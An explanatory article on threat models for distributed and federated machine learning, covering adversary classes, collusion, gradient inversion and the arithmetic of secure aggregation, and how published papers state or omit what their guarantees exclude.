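# Threat models for distributed machine learning: choosing the adversaries a system must resist and stating what is left out

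## Distributed training and what a threat model states

Distributed machine learning trains one model on many machines. The machines may all be in one company's data centre, or they may be phones, hospital servers or rented computers whose owners do not know one another. Training depends on messages between the machines, and someone who can read, alter or forge those messages may learn about the training data or damage the model. A threat model states which adversaries a system must resist, what those adversaries can do, and which attacks the designers leave out. A guarantee's scope is the boundary between the attacks it covers and those it excludes.

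### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, data holders keep their data and send only the results of local computation. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for mobile phones. The server that runs the training is the coordinator, and the parties that compute for it are the participants. Papers on federated learning usually call them clients, and papers on decentralised training call them workers.

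Training goes in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, divides a round into five steps. The coordinator selects participants from those eligible (a phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi). It sends each of them a training program and the current parameters w, the list of numbers that make up the model. Participant k runs the program on its own data, which moves the parameters from w to some w_k, and returns the difference D_k = w_k − w as its update. The coordinator collects the updates, forms their weighted average, and finally applies that average to the model:

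new w = w + Σ_k (n_k / n) D_k

Here n_k is the number of training examples that participant k holds, and n is the total across all participants in the round. In McMahan and colleagues' version, participants return w_k and the coordinator averages those. The result is identical because the averaging weights n_k/n add up to one. In the simplest case, a participant takes a single step of gradient descent. It computes the gradient g_k, the vector of slopes of the model's error with respect to each parameter, and its update is D_k = −η g_k for some small step size η.

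In a toy example used later, a model has one parameter, w = 2, and three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples return updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3. Weighted by each participant's share of the examples, the updates contribute 0.04, −0.06 and 0.18, which sum to 0.16, so the new w is 2.16. Real systems are much larger. For phones, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges.

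### Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism

Inside a data centre, much the same arithmetic is called data parallelism. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it, each machine holds a full copy of the model, takes its share of a batch of examples and computes a gradient on that share. The machines then exchange these gradients over the network and combine them, typically through an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every machine with the same total, so the copies stay identical. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, estimate the size of a gradient as the number of parameters times the bytes per number, or about two gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each.

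When a model is too large for one machine, engineers can use pipeline parallelism, in which they cut the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and place each stage on its own machine. Each stage sends its activations, the intermediate values computed from the input, to the next stage. The next stage later sends back the gradients of the error with respect to those activations. By the formula of Avesani and colleagues, a batch of 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), with 2,048 two-byte values per token, makes a message of about 34 megabytes. This is far smaller than the gradient above, but it contains a separate vector for every token of training text in the batch, whereas a gradient adds up the effects of the whole batch.

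The two arrangements also differ in how sabotage spreads. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that the usual defence in data-parallel training is robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits the effect of a minority of bad ones. In a pipeline, activations go straight into the next stage, so there is no averaging step where such a rule could be applied. Corrupted activations can cause errors that grow through later layers, and a detector may flag an honest machine downstream of the malicious one. A proof about robust aggregation therefore does not apply to a pipeline, even if the attackers are the same.

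### How adversaries behave

Cryptographers distinguish adversaries by whether they follow the protocol. A semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, adversary follows it but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek define what a party sees, called its view, as its private input, its random choices and all the messages it has received. They defend this seemingly weak adversary model partly because it fits a common situation, in which the parties act honestly today but cannot be sure that nobody will break into their storage later.

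A malicious adversary has all the powers of a semi-honest one and may also depart from the protocol in any way. If the first participant in the toy case, which holds a tenth of the data, sends +50 instead of +0.4, its contribution becomes 5 and the new w is 7.12.

The word Byzantine comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (2019), first published in 1982, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system as traitors among generals who must agree on a plan by messenger. In machine learning, a Byzantine participant is one that may send arbitrary messages, through malice or fault. The term's scope varies between papers. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Byzantine machines can send the server anything but cannot corrupt the data stored on them. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine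 Learning* (2017), they can work together and know the whole system, including the server's rule for combining vectors and what the honest workers have proposed. That paper also assumes that honest workers draw their data independently from a common source, which is reasonable in a data centre but doubtful for phones, where each dataset reflects one person's habits.

Collusion means that corrupted parties pool what they know and coordinate what they send. In the toy case, this reduces privacy. The first participant can compare the old and new w, find a total change of 0.16 and subtract its own 0.04. The remaining 0.12 is the combined contribution of the other two. But if the first and second participants collude, they can subtract both their contributions and get 0.18, the third participant's contribution. If they also know the third's weight, 0.6, they can calculate its exact update.

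### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee has the form "protocol P provides property G against adversaries of class A, under assumptions S, except with probability d." Papers often leave readers to infer some of these parts, so two readers can disagree about whether the same claim is true.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives an example that states each part explicitly. Property G is differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the distribution of an output. The bound is set by a number ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The adversary can observe everything that happens on the server but not influence it, and can control up to a fraction γ of the participants. It cannot break the cryptography. The system provides privacy at level ε against this adversary. It might still provide some privacy against a stronger one, at a worse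 level ε₀ > ε, and might provide a better level ε′ < ε against an analyst who receives only the results. One system can therefore have three privacy levels, and quoting any of them without naming its adversary would be misleading.

Dolatabadi and colleagues state a threat model for pipeline training. Their adversaries are malicious workers who make up less than half of the workers at each stage. They make strong assumptions, namely that trusted verifier machines sit between the stages and all traffic passes through them, that honest workers handle the first and last layers, and that every worker is honest during a warm-up period at the start of training. They exclude collusion at first but relax this restriction later. The goal is for the verifiers to detect and exclude the malicious workers. They measure the success rate by experiment and report F1 scores (a measure that combines missed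 attackers with false alarms) above 90 per cent. Calling this "safe training on untrusted machines" would be wrong, because the machines that process user data and compute the loss must be trusted.

In cryptography, d is usually tiny. Evans and colleagues write it as 2^−σ plus a negligible term for the chance that the adversary breaks the encryption by computation, with σ typically 40 or 80. At σ = 40, the first term is about one in a trillion per execution. If a training run executes the protocol once in each of 10,000 rounds, that term adds up to at most about one in 110 million over the whole run.

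### Comparison with an ideal trusted party

Property G also needs a definition. Cryptographers define it by comparing the protocol with an imaginary trusted party, because it is hard to know when a list of forbidden outcomes is complete. In this ideal world, every party privately gives its input to the trusted party, which computes an agreed function F, returns the result and reveals nothing else. In the real world, the parties have only the protocol and one another. The protocol counts as secure if, for any effect an adversary can achieve against it, some adversary in the ideal world could achieve the same effect.

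To prove this for semi-honest adversaries, one constructs a simulator, an algorithm that produces a fake view from only the inputs and outputs of the corrupted parties. If no efficient test can distinguish the fake views from real ones, the corrupted parties learned nothing from the real protocol's messages that they could not have computed themselves.

Suppose the agreed output in the toy round is the weighted sum of the updates, and the coordinator is the corrupted party. The simulator receives 0.16, but the coordinator's real view contains +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3. No algorithm can recover those updates from 0.16, because infinitely many other triples have the same weighted sum. So the plain federated round is not a secure protocol for computing the sum. Secure aggregation protocols, which show the coordinator the sum but no individual update, are designed to pass this test.

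The test does not cover several risks. The agreed output may reveal private data. With only two participants, either can subtract its own contribution from the sum to find the other's, even if a fully trustworthy third party computes the sum. It therefore helps to distinguish input privacy, which hides the data during the computation, from output privacy, which limits what the result reveals about them. The test also does not limit what a corrupted party submits. A malicious participant could give +50 to the trusted party, who would add it like any other number, so a proof of this kind does not protect against poisoning, the corruption of data or updates to damage or steer the model. A malicious party may also stop sending messages. Evans and colleagues remark that proofs against malicious adversaries usually allow the adversary to block the honest parties' output in this way, and that authors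 generally do not state this exception.

### "The data never leave the device"

Claims of this sort are common in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues write that a participant's dataset is "never uploaded to the server", and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses a similar phrase, although it adds that the basic system has no formal privacy guarantee. The statement is accurate about where the raw records are, but a reader may well take it to mean that nobody else can learn what they contain. Whether that is true depends on which adversary is trying to learn it.

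The first adversary is an eavesdropper on the line between a phone and the coordinator. The records do not cross that line, but the updates do, and the eavesdropper can copy any that are sent unencrypted. If the assumptions include sound encryption, with keys that only the two ends hold, the eavesdropper gets little more than the size and timing of the messages. The claim then holds for the messages' content, but because of the encryption, which the sentence does not mention. Keeping the records on the phone only means that a failure of the encryption would expose the updates and not the records.

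Encrypting the connection does not stop the coordinator from reading the updates, since it has to read them to average them. McMahan and colleagues give a simple case in which the updates reveal what a user typed. Let the model's input be a list of word counts, x_j for word j, and let the model score a text by the sum of w_j x_j. For a single text, the gradient with respect to w_j is x_j times a factor common to all words. If the user never typed word j, that entry is zero, so the non-zero entries show which words the user typed. They add that the sum of many gradients from a dense neural network is harder to attack, though attacks remain possible, and in some settings an attacker can infer a whole training example from an update. An update may still reveal a password even though, as they argue, it cannot contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. The broader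 reading of the sentence is therefore false in general, even if the coordinator is only semi-honest, and McMahan and colleagues themselves say that some trust in the server is still necessary.

Another participant receives only the successive versions of w, not the updates. As in the toy case, it can subtract its own contribution from the change between rounds, if the coordinator selects it again in time to see the new version. The remainder is a mixture of everyone else's contributions. In a round with thousands of phones, this mixture usually reveals little about any one of them, so the claim is at least plausible against a single curious participant. The claim fails against an adversary who controls all but one of the participants in a round, because the remainder is then one person's update. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how many colluding participants class A allows.

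A trained model depends on its training data, so someone who took no part in the training and saw no updates may still be able to query the model and infer whether a particular record was in that data. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone who attempts this on a deployed model as an external adversary. Storing the records on the device does not prevent the attack, and neither does encrypting the updates or hiding them from the coordinator. A guarantee against this adversary has to limit how far the final parameters can depend on any one record, as differential privacy does.

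## Listing the adversaries by position, knowledge and resources

To fill in the class A in a guarantee, someone writing a threat model needs a list of the people and organisations that could attack the system. They should make the list before deciding what is in scope, and include adversaries the designers expect to leave out. Otherwise a reader cannot tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

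### The adversary record

It helps to give every adversary a record with the same six fields: position, knowledge, timing, number, collusion and resources.

An adversary's position is the place from which it can read, alter or withhold something. The adversary may be a participant, the coordinator, or someone on the network who can intercept the messages between them. A hardware host, such as a cloud provider, runs another party's code on its machine. A software supplier writes code that the other parties run, such as a training library or a phone app. A user of the trained model can query it, and may be able to read its parameters if the model is on the user's own device. One organisation can hold several positions. If the firm that runs the coordinator also writes the phone app, its record should include the power to change what the phones compute.

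*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes three levels of knowledge of the model. A black-box adversary cannot inspect the parameters, a white-box adversary can read the current ones, and a "stale whitebox" adversary has only an older version, for instance from taking part in an earlier round. The black-box assumption rarely fits federated learning, since the coordinator sends the model to every participant. The record should also include whether the adversary knows the rule for combining updates and whether it knows anything about other participants' data.

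An adversary's timing includes when it takes over machines, whether it attacks once or in every round, and whether it can change its attack as training proceeds. Suppose a protocol draws 50 phones at random from a million to hold the keys for a round, and an adversary can take over 100 phones. If it has to choose them before the draw, the expected number of its phones among the 50 is 0.005. If it can wait until after the draw, it can take over all 50. Cryptographers call the first case static corruption and the second adaptive corruption. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also calls an attack with fixed settings "static", so a writer who uses that word should say what is fixed.

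It is best to give the number of corrupted parties both as a count and as a share of the total. Parties can collude within a round, when current participants coordinate their updates, or across rounds, when earlier participants pass on what they learned to later ones. Parties in different positions, such as a participant and the coordinator, can also collude. An adversary's resources are the people, time, money and existing infrastructure it can use.

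Suppose the maker of a phone keyboard trains a model on 100 million phones. The coordinator selects 5,000 phones at random in each of 1,000 rounds. A criminal group has distributed an altered copy of the app and wants the model to suggest a fraudulent web address after certain phrases.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Participant, with full control of the training program and the data on each phone it holds |
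| Knowledge | The model's structure and the averaging rule; current parameters whenever the coordinator selects one of its phones, older ones otherwise; nobody else's data or individual updates |
| Timing | Holds its phones before training starts and gains none later; acts in about 63 per cent of rounds; can change its attack between rounds |
| Number | 20,000 phones, or 0.02 per cent of the population |
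| Collusion | Complete among its own phones, within and across rounds; none with the coordinator |
| Resources | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |

With 0.02 per cent of the phones, the group gets on average one of the 5,000 places in each round. Its chance of getting none is about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Any single phone has only about a 5 per cent chance of being selected during the whole run, but the group would send about a thousand bad updates in that time. A designer who considered phones one at a time would conclude that an attacker acts at most once, and might test a defence only against a single bad update.

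A writer can shorten a long list of such records by removing any adversary that another one on the list could imitate. For example, a participant that controls its updates directly could send any update that would result from corrupting its data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* therefore argues that an effective defence against update poisoning by a white-box adversary would also stop data poisoning. But the survey also notes that far more participants may be able to poison data than to poison updates. If someone persuades two million people to type the same odd phrase, the record for 20,000 altered phones does not cover the result. Removing an adversary is safe only if the one kept in its place is at least as numerous.

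### How published frameworks divide the adversaries

Published frameworks cover some of these fields and omit others. A table in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts adversaries by where they gain access. Someone with root access (full administrative control) to a participant's device sees the messages that device receives in the rounds it joins, while someone with root access to the server sees every message sent to it in all rounds. Engineers and analysts may see many output models, including successive versions from training runs with different settings. The rest of the world can access the deployed model, which may be on hundreds of millions of devices. The table treats root access the same whether it was granted or gained by breaking in, which is useful because it covers the possibility that an honest company's server is compromised. It has no row for the network,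 the hardware host or the software supplier, although a host's administrator would have the access described in the server row.

A simpler division separates insiders from outsiders. Dang and colleagues' external adversaries include attackers of the deployed model, eavesdroppers, and people who replay or alter traffic. Their internal adversaries include compromised participants, curious aggregators, compromised gateways (devices that collect updates from several others), free riders who want the model without doing the work, and Sybils (false identities that one party creates to gain influence). The division is easy to remember, but readers can infer little from it about what an adversary can do. A free rider and a curious aggregator are both insiders, yet the aggregator may see every update while the free rider may see only its own.

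A short list can also look complete when it is not. Cartmell and Williams (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems*, propose a "unified" threat model for networks of small connected devices. Its three adversaries are a semi-honest server, a malicious participant and an eavesdropper. The paper includes membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, but lists no adversary who only queries the finished model. It also assumes that the server "may be untrusted", which leaves it unclear whether a server that breaks the protocol is in scope. Cartmell and Williams would have had to settle this if they had written out a record for each adversary.

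The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. CADE's summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, lists the objectives as breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. These objectives help connect a record to the property G in a guarantee. The keyboard group could pursue any of them from the same phones, by sending large random updates to ruin the model, planting its web address, or studying successive models for traces of what other people typed. A defence against one of these attacks may not stop the others, so each record needs checking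 against every property the system promises.

The most detailed published scale of adversary resources comes from the policy research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five grades of "operational capacity", developed in consultation with experts, and the report as a whole draws on interviews with 32 experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

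| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; also insiders, who have fewer resources but significant access |
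| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, including legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The keyboard group is at OC3. The budget per person is $100,000 at both OC3 and OC4, and much of the difference between the two levels is in what a state can provide. An OC4 adversary can use the state's power to intercept communications, so a threat model that includes one should normally also give it a position on the network.

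RAND's scale has limits when applied to distributed training. RAND built it to describe operations that steal a model's weights, where much of the effort goes into gaining access. An amateur can gain a participant's position with almost no effort by joining a training run that is open to anyone, so the grade cannot replace the position field. RAND also set aside threats to a model's integrity, including training-data poisoning, so a designer cannot use its estimates of which attacks adversaries at each grade can carry out to judge who could poison a model.

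Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who judged software supply-chain attacks, such as planting bad code in an open-source component, to be feasible at every grade, including OC1. The experts thought weaker attackers would find it much harder to compromise the hardware supply chain. These ratings concern theft, but malicious code in a training library could alter updates as easily as copy files, so even a team that expects only amateurs needs a record for the software supplier.

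### The boundary of structured transparency

Some frameworks start from properties and reach the adversaries indirectly. Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, use structured transparency, a framework with five requirements for systems that process other people's data. Two of them are input privacy and output privacy, and the other three are:

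- input verification, which confirms that an update comes from an authorised party;
- output verification, which confirms that the parties processed the inputs honestly and that the result is correct;
- flow governance, which gives data owners control over who uses their data.

An adversary could obtain the same medical record by inferring it from the trained model, intercepting an update, hacking the data holder's file server, or walking into the building and taking the disk. Usynin and colleagues place inference from the model inside the framework, under output privacy, and recommend differential privacy against it. They leave interception to transport layer security (TLS), the standard encryption for internet connections. Hacking the site to steal the dataset falls outside the framework because the attack does not go through the learning system, and physical intrusion falls outside because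 it is a matter of physical security.

This boundary is coherent for a framework about what a computation reveals, and Usynin and colleagues call security a prerequisite for any private system. But a project could meet all five requirements and still have its records stolen in a burglary. Usynin and colleagues also recommend reserving the word "trustworthy" for systems that satisfy all the principles they discuss, and a data holder who reads that word will probably expect protection against burglary too.

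### Reasons for leaving an attack out

Authors give several kinds of reason for excluding an attack, and some are easier for a reader to check than others. Most of the examples here come from the threat-model sections of two papers. *Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for training models on a cloud provider's machines inside enclaves, which are trusted execution environments built into certain Intel processors. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that lets participants in federated learning prove later that they helped to train a model. In FedPoP, the coordinator and the service provider that deploys the model are semi-honest, while some participants may be malicious and try to forge a proof.

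A common reason for excluding an attack is that another control deals with it. In FedPoP, İşler and colleagues assume secure and authenticated channels, which they say HTTPS can provide. They promise that a participant can prove it took part without the service provider learning its identity, but they exclude identification by internet address and suggest using an anonymity network such as Tor. A reader can check this reason by looking for the control in the deployed system. If an operator installs FedPoP with HTTPS but without Tor, the provider sees the address each proof comes from, and the promised anonymity may do little to protect someone on a home connection.

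Usynin and colleagues write that physical access to the data owner "cannot be mitigated regardless of the privacy measures deployed". Plinius comes close to a counterexample. Yuhala and colleagues designed it for an adversary who has physical access to the hardware and controls all the software outside the enclave, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending them to main memory, so someone who removes the memory modules gets those data only as ciphertext. Usynin and colleagues' claim may still hold for a site where the original records are stored unencrypted, but it is too broad to apply to every machine in a training system.

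A threat model can reasonably exclude an attack because of its cost if it specifies which attacker would bear that cost. RAND assigns each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack. Of its 38 attack methods, eight are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A system that aims to resist only OC3 can omit defences against those eight, and readers worried about states can tell that the system is not meant for them. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but warns that a state that already has such a tool can reuse it for much less. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, so there is weaker evidence for claims that an attack is too expensive for a state. Yuhala and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot open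 the processor package, but they don't state what opening it would cost or which attacker they have in mind. Processor makers publish their own exclusions, which may supply some of this information.

Papers also commonly set an attack aside because others have studied it. Yuhala and colleagues exclude denial of service and side channels (clues such as timing or memory access patterns that reveal secret data), saying that solutions exist and citing some. Those solutions protect Plinius only if someone builds them in. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, however, considers it challenging for enclaves to exclude all side channels. The exclusion of denial of service covers only part of the threat. Plinius saves encrypted copies of the model so that training can resume after a crash or after the cloud provider stops the job to free the machine. A provider that stops the job and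 refuses to restart it is out of scope.

The survey itself makes this type of exclusion when it omits the malicious coordinator from its discussion of attacks on the model's performance. It grants that whoever compromises the coordinator can easily attack the model. The stated reason for the omission is that research on detecting such a coordinator looks similar in federated learning and in data centres. That is a sensible way to shorten a survey, but it is unrelated to how likely or harmful the attack is. An engineer who copies the survey's list of attacks into a threat model would leave out the most powerful adversary for a reason that doesn't apply to their system.

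Some exclusions are unexplained, which leaves readers to work out the consequences and decide whether they matter. İşler and colleagues assume that participants do not poison their updates and declare poisoning out of scope, without saying why. The assumption is awkward because their malicious participants are willing to forge proofs and impersonate one another. They also want a proof of participation to support a claim of ownership, but a participant that sent random numbers would receive the same proof as one that trained honestly.

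Exclusions may also appear as assumptions elsewhere in a paper. Yuhala and colleagues assume that the enclave's code is correct and does not deliberately leak secrets, which removes the software supplier from the list of adversaries. They partly support this assumption by keeping some of the code outside the enclave, which they report cut the code that users must trust by about 44 per cent. FedPoP assumes that no adversary corrupts both the coordinator and the service provider, but states this in the security analysis, several pages after the threat model. The assumption matters because the coordinator knows who took part in each round and could give the provider the list.

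The limit on malicious participants in FedPoP also changes between sections. The threat model allows "at most threshold-many", where the threshold t is the number of participants needed to sign a proof, but the theorem allows only t − 1. The theorem must be right, since t colluding participants could sign anything. İşler and colleagues set t to the number of participants minus the number of tolerated dropouts, so with 100 participants and 30 tolerated dropouts, at most 69 participants can be malicious. For simplicity, their construction also assumes that a trusted dealer creates everyone's keys, though they mention protocols that could replace the dealer. The threat model omits the dealer, but a dishonest one could keep copies of the keys and forge a signature alone.

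## Deciding how far to trust the coordinating server

A threat model can treat the coordinator as trusted, semi-honest or malicious, and that choice determines which protections the participants need.

If the participants trust the coordinator, an encrypted connection to it keeps their updates private in transit. The coordinator can also itself add the noise for differential privacy. Trusting it means trusting its operator, every administrator with root access and the defences that keep intruders out. A semi-honest coordinator only reads what it receives, while a malicious one can also send participants an altered model.

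The semi-honest assumption fits a thief who copies the server's logs after training, because the thief can no longer change what the server sent. It does not fit an intruder who controls the server during a round. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) calls the assumption "contrived" when the operator itself wants the data, since the operator can change what the server does. That criticism is fair when the operator acts as a whole, but an employee of a large company may be able to read logs without being able to release an altered model. In that case, a designer can defend the semi-honest assumption, but should name the internal review that stops such releases.

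An operator that also writes the participants' software could make the phones upload the raw records, and no protocol between phone and server would prevent that. Fowl and colleagues exclude this case and let their attacker change only the model's structure and parameters. They point to services that let outside organisations train their own models on users' devices. These organisations supply the model but cannot change the app, so a threat model for such a service should list control of the model among the coordinator's powers.

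### What a semi-honest coordinator can infer from one update

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training data from an update. In the simplest case, it takes one division. Suppose the first layer of a model computes w·x + b for a record x, where w is a row of weights and b is a single number, the bias. The layer then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces all others with zero. When w·x + b is positive, the gradient is δx with respect to w and δ with respect to b, where δ is the slope of the error with respect to the row's output. If x = (3, 5) and δ = 0.2, the coordinator receives (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and can recover x by dividing the first by the second.

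A batch makes this harder because the records' gradients are summed. If the batch also contains the record (1, 9), with the same δ, the coordinator receives (0.8, 2.8) and 0.4, and dividing them gives (2, 7), the average of the two records. However, a record for which w·x + b is negative adds nothing to that row's gradient. A layer has many rows, and if exactly one record in the batch activates a row, that row's gradient exposes the record. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens without any tampering in networks that begin with a fully connected layer, where every row takes the whole record as input. Large batches still expose some records, though a smaller share of them.

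For other networks, the attacker has to search by inventing a record and a label, computing the gradient they would produce, and adjusting them until this gradient matches the real one. Boenisch and colleagues found that such searches often end at the wrong record, partly because different batches can produce nearly identical gradients. Some early attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the labels, and several worked only if the participant computed its gradient on a single record. Batch statistics, the averages that some networks compute over each batch to rescale their values, can also help an attacker, but only if participants send them to the server. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues reported that the best of these attacks had recovered 28 per cent of the images in a batch of 48, by a generous measure of success and with labels that rarely repeated.

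These limits are a weak reason for leaving gradient inversion out of scope. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attacks in which semi-honest coordinators recover records exactly from batches of up to 200 records, provided the batch is smaller than the number of values in a record. Images usually meet this condition, but tables of personal data seldom do. Fowl and colleagues also observe that many nominally semi-honest attacks worked on models that suited them, such as very wide models or models with special activation functions. The coordinator normally chooses the model's structure, so a curious operator could follow the protocol and still pick a structure that leaks data. A designer who relies on large batches for privacy should therefore specify the smallest batch allowed, the model's structure and everything that participants send besides the gradient.

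### Secure aggregation, step by step

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known protocol for secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. The protocol is designed for phones, which cannot contact one another directly and often drop out partway through a round.

The protocol works with whole numbers modulo some R, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In the toy round from the first section, the three weighted updates were 0.04, −0.06 and 0.18. In hundredths, with R = 100, they become 4, 94 (which stands for −6) and 18.

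Each pair of participants first agrees on a random number, called a pairwise mask. The lower-numbered participant adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. If the masks are 37 for participants 1 and 2, 81 for participants 1 and 3, and 55 for participants 2 and 3, the three send 22, 12 and 82. The coordinator learns nothing from any one of these numbers alone, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely. The masks cancel in the sum, and the total of 116 wraps around to 16, or 0.16.

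A real mask is as long as the update, which may have millions of entries. To avoid exchanging whole masks, each pair agrees only on a short seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a mask. They get the seed through Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which each party combines its secret key with the other's public key and both arrive at the same secret number.

If participant 3 drops out before sending its masked update, the masks 81 and 55 stay in the sum and make it wrong. To prepare for this, each participant splits its secret key into shares before sending any masked update. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. Each participant encrypts one share for every other participant, and the coordinator passes the shares on. When participant 3 drops out, at least t survivors send the coordinator their shares of its key. The coordinator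 rebuilds the key, recomputes the two masks and removes them from the sum.

This repair can expose participant 3's contribution if the coordinator also has its masked update of 82. The update may simply arrive late, after the coordinator has rebuilt the key, or a malicious coordinator may have received it on time and lied. In either case, the coordinator can remove the masks by computing 82 + 81 + 55, which wraps around to 18, participant 3's contribution.

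Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask. Each participant adds a self-mask, generated from a seed of its own, and distributes shares of that seed as well. For each participant, the coordinator must then ask the survivors for either shares of the key, if the participant dropped out, or shares of the self-mask seed, if its update arrived. Honest survivors never release both kinds for the same participant. With self-masks of 60 and 13, participants 1 and 2 would send 82 and 25, which add up to 7. If participant 3 has dropped out, the coordinator subtracts the self-masks (73 in total) and the leftover pairwise masks (136) and gets 98, which stands for −2, the sum of 4 and −6. If participant 3's update arrived late, its self-mask would still hide it from the coordinator.

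The protocol adds a modest amount of traffic. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit values, each participant transmits 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts add far more work for the server, which has to recompute the masks that a dropped participant shared with each survivor. In simulations with 500 participants and 100,000 values, the server's running time rose from 2 seconds with no dropouts to 143 seconds when 30 per cent dropped out. These measurements are for the semi-honest version, and Bonawitz and colleagues expect the version against malicious coordinators to have only slightly more overhead. However, the secrets from one aggregation cannot be reused in the next, so every round needs a new setup. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a later protocol for whole training sessions that avoids this.

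### The threshold and the number of colluders

The threshold t also limits how many participants may collude with the coordinator. If all parties are semi-honest, the proof requires only that the number of colluding participants, c, be smaller than t. With 20 participants and t = 11, up to ten can collude. But the proof guarantees only that the colluding parties learn nothing beyond the sum of the honest updates. If only 11 participants complete the round and ten of them collude, that sum is a single participant's update. The sum can include as few as t − c honest updates, so a designer should set a minimum for t − c.

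A malicious coordinator can also lie about who dropped out. To expose participant u, it needs both u's key and u's self-mask seed, so it tells some participants that u dropped out and others that u's update arrived. Each of the n − c honest participants then releases one share concerning u. The c colluders hand over both of theirs. The coordinator collects at most

(n − c) + 2c = n + c

shares in all, and it needs t of each kind, or 2t. The attack is therefore impossible if 2t > n + c.

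The version of the protocol for malicious coordinators adds a checking round in which every participant signs the list of those whose updates arrived. Each participant releases its shares only after seeing t valid signatures on the same list. The arithmetic is the same, because an honest participant signs only one list while a colluder can sign two.

For n = 20, the condition gives the following limits. The protocol needs t participants to finish, so it tolerates n − t dropouts.

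| Threshold t | Most colluders | Most dropouts | Fewest honest updates in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 14 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 17 | 13 | 3 | 4 |

With t = 11, a second colluder is enough to break the protocol. The coordinator sends one list to nine of the 18 honest participants and a different list to the other nine. The two colluders sign both lists and supply shares of both kinds, so each list has 11 signatures and the coordinator has 11 shares of each kind.

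The security theorem in Bonawitz and colleagues states the same condition, 2t > n + c. Their general advice is slightly more cautious. They recommend a threshold just above n/2 (11 here) for a coordinator without colluders and just above 2n/3 (14 here) for one with colluders. At a threshold of 14, their advice allows up to six colluders, while the theorem allows seven. Both limits are safe, but someone checking a threat model should know which one it uses.

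As with other proofs of this kind, malicious participants can still poison the sum or stop the round, here by sending malformed shares. Bonawitz and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

### Why participants need certified keys

The count above assumes that the 19 other participants exist. Phones cannot contact one another, so the coordinator relays every public key and every encrypted share. If nobody else vouches for the keys, the coordinator can generate 19 key pairs and present the public keys to participant u as those of the other participants. Participant u will then encrypt all its shares for the coordinator, which can rebuild both of u's secrets and remove the masks. No threshold prevents this, because the coordinator controls every other participant that u deals with.

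Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public-key infrastructure, in which a trusted party confirms which key belongs to which participant. Alternatively, they assume that the coordinator passes on the first set of keys honestly and becomes malicious only afterwards. This weaker assumption could cover an intruder who arrives mid-round, but if the next round repeats the setup, the intruder can tamper with it.

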